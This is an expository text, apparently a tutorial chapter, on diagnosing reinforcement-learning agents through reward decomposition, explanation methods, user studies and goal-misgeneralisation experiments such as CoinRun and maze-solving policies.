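Removing the added reward terms changes the kind of formation the agents adopt but has little or no effect on whether they coordinate. Whether the reward appears to matter therefore depends on how broadly the experimenter defines the behaviour. The agents coordinate under all seven rewards, but the knights form a front line under only some of them.

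The claim that coordination comes from the structure of the task alone is slightly too strong, because agents trained with the unmodified reward still learn from a reward. The seven-way comparison shows that none of the six modifications is necessary for coordination. Measuring how much apparent coordination occurs without learning would require agents that are untrained or receive no reward. For example, agents that all head for the same zombies will bunch together without cooperating.

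Ševčík also changed the game so that archers could break shields too. Across the trained teams, the knights' survival had been the best predictor of how long a team lasted, but this link weakened after the change. Removing reward terms could not have revealed that, because the rule about shields is part of the environment.

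## Reading reward terms inside one trained agent

An ablation compares groups of agents and requires many training runs. To learn which reward terms influenced a particular choice by one trained agent, an experimenter can instead split the agent's action values into one part per term.

### One value for each reward term

An action value is a discounted sum of future rewards, and each of those rewards is a weighted sum of terms. Adding up the terms separately gives

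$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big]$$

Here $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the component value of term $i$, the expected discounted total of that term if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The components add up to the ordinary action value because they all describe the same policy. Researchers call this split value decomposition.

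In a gridworld, the component values of a fixed policy satisfy one set of linear equations for each reward term, which a computer can solve exactly. In a larger environment, an experimenter can place the agent in a state, force the action, let the agent continue, and add up each logged term over many runs.

An agent can also learn component values while it trains. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adapts SAC, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, by giving its value networks one output per reward term. Each output learns from its own term, and the algorithm adds the weighted outputs together when it improves the policy. Because the weights are not part of the component values, an experimenter can change a weight during training and keep what the networks have learned about each term.

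Learning several predictions is harder than learning one, and in tests on eight simulated environments, the simplest version did clearly worse than ordinary SAC. This was partly because SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overvaluing actions. Taking the lower estimate separately for each term made the totals too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took every term from the network with the lower total, and added a method for handling updates that would change a network in conflicting ways. With both changes, the agent performed slightly better than SAC overall.

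### Parts that follow different policies

An older design looks almost the same, but its numbers mean something else. The hybrid reward architecture, or HRA, comes from van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, and also has one output per reward term. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets the two kinds of update side by side. After a step that earns $r_i$ and leads to state $s'$, value decomposition moves the estimate for term $i$ towards

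$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

while HRA moves it towards

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

(The weights are left out here.) In the first case, every term uses the action that is best overall. In the second, each term uses the action that is best for it alone, so different terms can be based on different futures.

In the checkpoint maze, an HRA agent in the cell next to the goal would turn back, whereas the best agent would enter the goal. The HRA agent's value for turning back is the sum of three parts, which are calculated separately. The checkpoint part is 8.35, the value of returning to the tile and looping forever. The goal part is 9.03, the value of turning round again and entering the goal. The step part is −0.29, based on finishing as soon as possible. The sum is 17.1, although no policy in the maze can earn more than 9.9. Entering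 the goal gets only 9.9, because the episode ends and no part can add anything afterwards.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) reports the same fault in a trained agent. In its gridworld, the agent could collect gold bars worth 10 points each or end the episode by taking a treasure worth 15. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against the wall until the episode ran out. Its gold component predicted more gold for every action except the one that would have taken the treasure. Agents whose components shared a policy learned the best route, and their component values were close to the exact ones.

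Van Seijen and colleagues designed HRA to speed up learning, not to explain an agent's behaviour. They used it to reach above-human scores in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, but acknowledged that the summed values generally don't lead to the best policy. For fruit collection in a 10 by 10 grid, they got better results by having each part predict the rewards of an agent that moves at random. Those predictions add up correctly, but they describe the random agent rather than the trained one.

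A milder version of the problem arises with SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of the policy it follows during training, including random exploratory moves. Most experimenters switch exploration off after training, so the component values reflect exploratory accidents that the finished agent will no longer have. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this with the shared-policy update above, which they prove converges to the correct component values when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action.

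### Explaining one choice

Given component values, the reward difference explanation for choosing action $a_1$ over $a_2$ is the list of differences

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = w_i\,\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_1) - Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_2)\big]$$

with one entry per reward term. A positive entry is a reason for the choice and a negative entry is a reason against it.

In the checkpoint maze, the best agent turns back if it is one step beyond the tile. Under the best policy, the two directions compare as follows, with the weights included:

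| Reward term | Turning back | Going on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 10.26 | 0 | +10.26 |
| Step | −2.00 | −0.45 | −1.55 |
| Goal | 0 | 8.15 | −8.15 |
| Total | 8.26 | 7.69 | +0.56 |

The goal appears under "going on" because the best policy walks to the goal from two steps beyond the tile.

With three terms this table is easy to read, but a reward with fifteen terms needs something shorter. The minimal sufficient explanation starts by adding up everything that counts against the choice. It then takes the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs this total:

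$$d = \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0} |\Delta_i|, \qquad \text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M} |M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{i \in M} \Delta_i > d$$

An algorithm can find this set by adding reasons, largest first, until their sum exceeds $d$. In the table, $d$ is 9.69, so the checkpoint term alone is sufficient.

A second set, MSX⁻, contains the disadvantages that make every reason in MSX⁺ necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the total of MSX⁺ after its weakest reason is removed. Here MSX⁺ has only one reason, so the remaining total is zero and any single disadvantage is enough. The rule selects the largest, which is the goal, so the full explanation is that turning back earns the checkpoint reward but gives up the goal.

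This list leaves out the step penalty, even though raising that penalty from 0.1 to 0.14 would make the agent go on. "Sufficient" means only that the listed reasons outweigh the rest at their current values, so a designer looking for the easiest fix needs the whole table. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) traces the idea of listing only sufficient reasons to 2009 work on planning, before it was used with reward terms.

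The method cannot explain the agent's choice on the tile itself, which is where an observer would most want an explanation. Stepping to either neighbouring cell gives 9.74 for the checkpoint, −2.00 for steps and 0 for the goal, so all three differences are zero. These values are calculated on the assumption that the agent follows its usual policy after the first action, and that policy returns to the tile from both sides. An experimenter has to look for states where the first action changes what happens later, such as the cell one step beyond the tile.

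### Telling two looping agents apart

That cell can also separate an agent that loops because looping is worth more from one that loops because it never found the goal. Suppose the second agent turns back from anywhere in the corridor and has learned accurate values for doing so. Its differences between turning back and going on would be quite unlike those of the first agent:

| Agent | Checkpoint | Step | Goal | Total |
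|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned what the goal is worth | +10.26 | −1.55 | −8.15 | +0.56 |
| Never reached the goal | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |

For the second agent, going on only delays the next checkpoint reward by two steps. No reward component favours going on over turning back, and the goal component is zero for both actions.

This comparison only works if the experimenter reads the values the agent learned. Exact values calculated from the first agent's policy and the rules of the maze would show what that policy will earn, but not whether the agent's network predicts it correctly.

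### Checking the predictions

Learned component values can be wrong, and errors are easier to notice in one term than in a total. MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's predictions in Lunar Lander with the rewards the agent later collected. Most matched well, but the predicted landing reward stayed flat at the end of the episode when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the network had no information about how soon the reward would come. Adding a timer to the observations greatly improved the predictions.

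Another simple check is whether each component's predicted value has the right sign. A penalty's true value can never be positive, but Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive predictions for the speed penalty in their HRA lander. They traced these to the optimiser, which could produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw predictions for the crash penalty drift around zero once the agent could land. Forcing these predictions to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent learned.

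The maze allows tighter checks. The checkpoint component can't exceed 10.26, the total from collecting the reward every second step, and the step component can't fall below −2.00, the total from incurring the penalty forever. A prediction of 14 for the checkpoint component is therefore wrong under any policy.

### How much a term influences an action

An experimenter can't list every action when the actions are continuous, such as the thrust of an engine. MacGlashan and colleagues propose a measure called influence for this case. Ideally, the influence of a term would be the distance between the best action under the full reward and the best action under the reward without that term. Computing this would require a new agent for each term, so they estimate it from the present agent's values:

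$$I_i^{\pi}(s) = \eta\, \big\lVert \nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar a$ is the action the agent takes, $Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}$ is the action value with component $i$ left out, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_a$ gives the change in the action that would raise the value fastest. A term's fractional influence is its influence divided by the total for all terms, and lies between 0 and 1.

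A reward term can have a large value but hardly any influence on which action the agent chooses. If a lander will collect about 100 points for landing however it fires its engine in the next instant, the landing term is large but doesn't favour one thrust over another.

The estimate is less informative than the ideal measure. Since $Q^{\pi} - Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}$ is $w_i Q_i^{\pi}$, the formula reduces to the steepness of term $i$ alone. Suppose an agent chooses a number $a$, and its two components are $-(a-1)^2$ and $-9a^2$. The best compromise is $a = 0.1$. Removing the first component would move the best action by 0.1, while removing the second would move it by 0.9, so the second matters far more. But their slopes at 0.1 are 1.8 and −1.8, so the formula gives both the same influence. With two smooth terms, this happens at every best action inside the allowed range, because the slopes have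 to cancel there. Influence therefore shows which terms affect an action, but may not show which one matters more.

In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged fractional influence over ten training runs. The crash penalty had a lot of influence early in training and less later, while the landing reward had almost none at first. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. Several other terms never had much influence and might be unnecessary.

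Juozapaitis and colleagues had already noticed that shaping dominated in a discrete-action version of the task, using a different algorithm. In a state near the landing pad, the minimal explanation for the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing consisted mainly of the speed and distance terms, although they had expected the crash penalty to matter most. They report that this pattern was typical of other decisions.

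The agreement between the two methods is reasonable evidence that shaping guides these landers' decisions from moment to moment, but weak evidence of a fault, because landing safely also requires slowing down near the pad. If a bonus is strictly potential-based and its potential is zero at the end of the episode, its component value is $-\Phi(s)$ for every action, so it cancels out of every reward difference. Lunar Lander's shaping terms are undiscounted differences between successive scores and don't cancel completely. If a designer intended a bonus to cancel, a large difference for that bonus would suggest an error in its formula or in the learned values.

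### The walker that stands still

MacGlashan and colleagues had a clearer problem to diagnose in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a simulated two-legged robot has to cross ground with obstacles. The robot receives a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling, with smaller terms for effort and head movement. An agent that moves at random falls much more often than it walks, so it encounters the penalty long before it gets much reward for progress.

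Early in training, the falling penalty had more influence than the forward reward. The predicted forward reward was close to zero, and the robot stood still in many episodes. As the robot improved, the forward reward became more influential than the penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging the agent from exploring.

They tested this by training agents with a penalty weight that rose from 0.01 to 1. Over ten trials, these agents made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 of a million training updates than agents with a constant weight of 1. This is much stronger evidence than the influence curves alone because they changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

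Both groups ended training on the same reward, and agents with the constant weight eventually learned good policies too. The early agents therefore stood still because they had not finished learning, not because the full reward favoured it over walking. A designer who saw them would not have needed to weaken the falling penalty permanently, only at the start of training.

The penalty's influence also varied within an episode. In one recorded run of a trained agent, the forward reward dominated except at the edge of a pit and in front of an obstacle that the robot couldn't pass. Standing still at the obstacle was better than falling, but the robot might have done better if more exploration had taught it to get past.

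*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) automates the choice of reward weights during training, using a language model and a separate value branch for each reward term. Anyone who later wants to trace such a robot's behaviour to its reward will need a log of the weights as well as the terms.

### Whether people understand the explanations

An explanation with correct numbers may still not help its reader. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* with 124 people who had no background in AI. The participants watched an agent choose one of four places to attack at each of 14 decision points in a simple strategy game. They predicted each attack before seeing it and, at the end, described how the agent made its decisions.

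One group of participants saw only the game. A second group also saw bars showing the component values of each action, and a third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a value. A fourth group saw the game with both the bars and the maps.

People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw the bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). However, participants earned credit for writing that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the bars showed predictions of that score, which may explain part of their advantage.

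Better descriptions didn't lead to reliably better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions. On three of them, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The result most relevant to finding faults is what Anderson and colleagues call the agent's paranoia. Its component values included large penalties for damaging its own side, even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent appeared to attack its own side only when it had no alternative. The agent had learned with SARSA, so the values still reflected random attacks that it made during training but no longer made. Only eight participants noticed the paranoia, all of whom had seen the bars. This is good evidence that the bars made the fault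 visible, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw them missed it.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine component values with other kinds of explanation. One such work, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), adds summaries of what the agent does in selected states. One selection method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the predicted return. The other samples states at random from recorded episodes, so common situations appear more often.

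Two online studies tested the summaries, one with a driving simulator (127 participants after screening) and one with Pacman (159). Each participant saw one of the two kinds of summary, with or without component values, and judged which reward terms each agent prioritised. Participants who saw component values did significantly better in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only when participants did not see component values.

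The clearest example is a driving agent trained with 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. Participants who saw component values judged its priorities correctly 55 percent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 44 percent with random states. Without component values, the rates were 26 and 18 percent. The confidence intervals for 55 and 44 percent overlap, so the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS here could be due to chance.

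Other features of the studies make the effect of component values hard to judge. Participants who saw component values looked at still images, while the others watched short videos. For Pacman, Septon and colleagues determined each agent's preferences partly from the same values that the bars displayed. They acknowledge that the task may have suited this kind of explanation too well. The agents also used HRA. Its values determine the agent's actions, so they can reveal its priorities, but they can be poor predictions of the rewards it will collect.

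Participants who saw component values answered correctly more often than those who watched videos, but were no more confident in their answers. Asking designers whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it did. A more relevant test here would give people agents with known faults and measure how often they found the responsible reward term, which neither study did.

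### When each reward arrives

A component value of 10.26 for the checkpoint could come from one large reward on the next step or from a reward of 1 on every second step forever. Only the second is a loop. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make this difference visible by splitting each component again, by time:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h R_{h,i}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

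where $R_{h,i}^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected amount of term $i$ that arrives $h$ steps after the action. Their method learns the expected total up to each step, then subtracts successive totals to find what arrives at each one. It can also predict the probability of an event, such as entering a tile.

They demonstrated the method on a small taxi game in which the taxi has to fetch a passenger without running out of fuel. Traffic makes each move fail with probability 0.1. With 10 units of fuel, the method predicted a pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off about 5 steps later, probably without refuelling. With 9 units, it predicted refuelling first and a pickup from about step 18 onwards. A single action value would have been lower in the second case but would not have shown that the taxi had changed its plan.

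Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones and describe them as accurate. The average error was typically less than 3 percentage points, but the largest errors ranged from 12 to 78 percentage points, depending on the event and on whether the taxi's policy would have chosen the action. When using the method to explain one surprising decision, it is therefore safer to check that decision exactly if the environment allows it. The researchers did not test whether people understand the explanations.

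The method covers a limited number of steps, and if that number is too small, it undervalues an endless loop, as also happens when an experimenter scripts the loop. For example, when the agent is one step beyond the tile in the maze, a 50-step explanation would correctly show a checkpoint reward every second step, but its totals would slightly favour going on to the goal.

### Why component values can't replace retraining

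Component values describe only the policy that the agent already has. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore warn against changing a weight in the sum, seeing which action then has the highest value, and concluding that a retrained agent would choose it.

The shortcut sometimes gives the right answer in the maze. One step beyond the tile, turning back is worth $10.26\,w - 2.00$, where $w$ is the checkpoint reward, and going on is worth 7.69. Going on therefore becomes better when $w$ falls below 0.945, exactly the threshold at which retrained agents should stop looping. The shortcut works here because the current policy already walks to the goal after one step in that direction.

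The same calculation fails on the tile. Without the checkpoint component, stepping to either side is worth −2.00, because both values assume that the agent will keep looping. They therefore don't show that an agent retrained without the checkpoint reward would walk to the goal and earn 7.21.

The shortcut can also make a dangerous change look harmless. For example, an agent trained with a checkpoint reward of 0.5 always walks to the goal. Four steps past the checkpoint tile, its checkpoint component is zero whether it steps forward or back, because even after a forced step back it would turn round and finish. Increasing the weight on that component leaves it at zero, so the shortcut can't show turning back becoming more attractive. But at a checkpoint reward of 2, going back to loop is worth 15.6 from that cell and finishing is worth 9.3, so a retrained agent that learned its reward well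 would turn back.

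## Behaviours that come from the training situations

An unintended behaviour can arise when it earns the same reward as the intended one in every training situation. In that case, no reward term is responsible for it.

Suppose the maze's designer drops the checkpoint reward and starts the agent in the middle of a corridor. The agent can see the goal, which lies 6 steps to the right in every training episode. Walking to the goal earns a return of 7.21, and so does always walking right. The designer then moves the goal 6 steps to the left. Walking to the goal still earns 7.21, but always walking right earns −2.00 because the agent never reaches the goal.

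No choice of reward weights could have separated these two policies in training. A policy's value depends on the reward and on its visit counts, $F^{\pi}$. These two policies act identically in every training episode, so they have identical visit counts and the same value under any reward. This is why reward-term ablation is uninformative here. Agents may walk right with or without the step penalty, and without the goal reward they don't learn anything.

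An agent that walks right in the new corridor shows goal misgeneralisation. An experimenter can find out which goal an agent learned by building situations in which the candidate goals lead to different places, then counting how often the agent goes to each.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

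The training levels varied a lot in layout, which taught the agent to handle new layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers separately counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck, so that they would not mistake a less capable agent for one with a different goal.

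Moving the coin showed that the agent was not heading for it, but the agent could have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

The same experiment showed that an agent's value predictions can mislead an experimenter about what it will do. The agent was trained with PPO, which trains an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to predict the return. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. With the permeable wall, the prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going. An experimenter who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop there. Component values can mislead in the same way when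 a separate network chooses the actions.

### A success rate needs a baseline

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but this is weak evidence that it had learned the right goal, because a baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50 percent. Most coins lie along the way, so an agent that keeps moving right will run into many of them.

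If the baseline also ran on 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is not due to chance. But the gap doesn't show that the agent was seeking coins, because the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava and so survived to pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

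A better baseline would have the trained agent's skill but no tendency to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so they may have had a slight tendency to go for the coin, which the description "move right" leaves out.

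If the goal in the corridor is equally likely to be on either side, an agent that always walks right will reach it in half the episodes, so the equivalent baseline is 50%.

### Objects, keys and aimless agents

Two features of one object can coincide in training, just as an object and a place do in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line at random positions in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, because the training reward was compatible with both.

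The unintended goal doesn't have to match the intended one perfectly. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

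Tests like these need a third category for episodes where the agent reaches neither goal. They also need controls with only one goal present, because if the agent can't reach an object even when it is the only goal, failing to reach it in the test doesn't show a preference against it.

When an agent ends up somewhere unexpected, it may be unclear whether it was pursuing another goal or just failing. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test that compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

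$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum gives the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over a list of possible rewards with prior weights $\eta$. The right-hand sum does the same for fixed policies $d$ that need not be pursuing anything. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two probabilities.

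The test was tried in a gridworld where each possible reward was for reaching one particular square. It gave a probability above 99.9 percent that a policy heading straight to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7 percent for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The sums soon become too large to calculate in complicated environments, and the result depends on the prior weights, so the method suits small agents best.

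### Preferences after one or two goals

An agent with several possible goals will favour some over others, and its training history can help predict which. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 298 agents in randomly generated 8 by 8 mazes. Each agent trained to reach one object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Many then trained on a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

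Twelve agents trained on a single object and 96 on two in turn. The other 190 had a wider range of training histories, which could also include a "distractor", an object that earned no reward. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one, if either, it reached first within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes that had never been goals.

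Nothing in training required an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, though not necessarily what the designer would have wanted.

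Among the twelve agents that trained on a single object without distractors, shape usually influenced these scores more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The greater influence of shape seems to contradict the behaviour of the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line, but there were exceptions even among Brown and Young's agents. The one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. It would be unsafe to assume that shape will outweigh colour in another environment.

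Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued the cross shape much less than one that trained only on the red cross. A designer who corrects an agent by training it on a new goal may therefore leave the old goal partly in place, even if the agent performs well on the new one.

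Each agent had only one seed, so any single agent's preferences could be partly accidental. The patterns across many agents are more reliable.

### Predicting preferences from training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a small model of how preferences form, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces each agent's 4.8 million network weights with a list of ten numbers, $\boldsymbol{w}$, and works in five steps:

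1. Describe each object by a list $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others.
2. Calculate the object's value, $v = \boldsymbol{\phi} \cdot S\boldsymbol{w}$. The matrix $S$ controls how quickly the model learns each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
3. Convert values into choices. Offered objects $a$ and $b$, the model picks $a$ with probability $e^{v_a}/(1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b})$. The 1 represents reaching neither object.
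4. Simulate training. For each goal in turn, adjust $\boldsymbol{w}$ by 100 steps of gradient ascent to increase $p + \tau h(p)$. Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal and $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy, which keeps $p$ from approaching 1. The next stage starts from the $\boldsymbol{w}$ that the last one produced.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $\boldsymbol{w}$ to reduce the error.

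The last step fits only 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share.

With no distractor, the simulated training stops changing $\boldsymbol{w}$ when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The change in the value of any other object $\boldsymbol{\phi}'$ is then

$$\Delta v(\boldsymbol{\phi}') = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right)\frac{\boldsymbol{\phi}' \cdot SS^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}_g}{\boldsymbol{\phi}_g \cdot SS^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}_g}$$

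where $\boldsymbol{\phi}_g$ describes the goal and $v_g$ is its value before training. The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal. The bracket is the amount by which the goal's value still has to rise.

This formula accounts for both effects in the two-stage agents. Training on a new goal that has little in common with the old one hardly changes the old one's value, so the old preference persists. If the new goal already has some value because it shares a feature with the old one, the bracketed term is smaller and the agent learns less. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, the value of a red cross starts at −1.38 and has to rise to 1.43. After training on a red diamond, it starts at −0.04, so training on the cross changes it only about half as much.

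The same fitted numbers give these predictions for three training histories:

| Trained on | Offered | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross or red diamond | Blue cross 56%, red diamond 12%, neither 32% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond or red cross | Blue diamond 29%, red cross 35%, neither 36% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | Blue diamond or red cross | Blue diamond 38%, red cross 50%, neither 12% |

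The agent in the last row is the most worrying. It has finished training on the red cross, but the model predicts it will go to its old goal first in more than a third of episodes.

Brown and Young measured prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. They compared their model with versions that ignore some of the training history, and tested whether a model fitted on agents with one goal could predict the behaviour of agents with two goals.

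| Model | Error, fitted on all agents | Error on two-goal agents, fitted on one-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

The model closes nearly four fifths of the gap between guessing and the separately fitted scores, which are the best any model of this type could achieve. It also predicts two-goal agents reasonably well, although none were used to fit it. Using only the last goal is much worse, which is good evidence that early training matters. But ignoring the order makes almost no difference in the first column, so the model captures little of the effect of order.

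Fitting the model took hundreds of trained agents, so someone with one suspect agent would do better to test that agent directly on pairs of objects. The model is more useful for comparing possible training sequences before running them.

### A policy that can be read

An experimenter can sometimes find the wrong goal by reading the policy. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree instead of a neural network to choose actions. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent observes. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to read.

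In one case study, an agent had to cross a small grid containing lava, with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The trained decision tree solved the task consistently, but its rules only made the agent follow the wall, by keeping an empty space on its left, and stopped it from stepping into lava. It had no rule for going around lava or finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one might expect from the tree's rules. Agents with ordinary neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading their weights. A new tree trained with random goal and lava positions had rules for avoiding lava and entering the goal, and it solved the new grids.

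The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but it may be closer to a capability failure under the distinction Langosco and colleagues draw, because an agent that gets stuck is not clearly pursuing a goal. Either way, the fault came from the unchanging training grid.

This kind of inspection only works if the tree is the policy. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it, but the tree can behave quite differently from the network. Training the tree directly avoids that problem but somewhat reduces performance. In Lunar Lander, SYMPOL's directly trained tree landed poorly, averaging −57 points compared with 241 for an ordinary network.

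### Inside a maze agent's network

Neural networks are much harder to read, but Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, made some progress in reading one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. The agent played a mouse looking for cheese, which in training was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

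Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would. Even after they allowed for the length of the path, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. A single label such as "goes to the corner" would describe this agent badly, because its choice varies with the maze.

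The network's activity about halfway through consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The most likely action at the deciding square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

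Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must also have tracked it in other ways.

These edits rule out the explanation that the mouse failed because the network could not detect cheese outside the usual region. They don't show that the channels represent a desire for cheese. A channel that only records the cheese's position would produce the same results if later parts of the network used that record to choose a direction.

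*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a signal that became misleading when the mazes changed. In the training mazes, a high total in channel 121 meant the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. In altered mazes with the same high total, the mouse still went up 95 percent of the time but usually missed the cheese.

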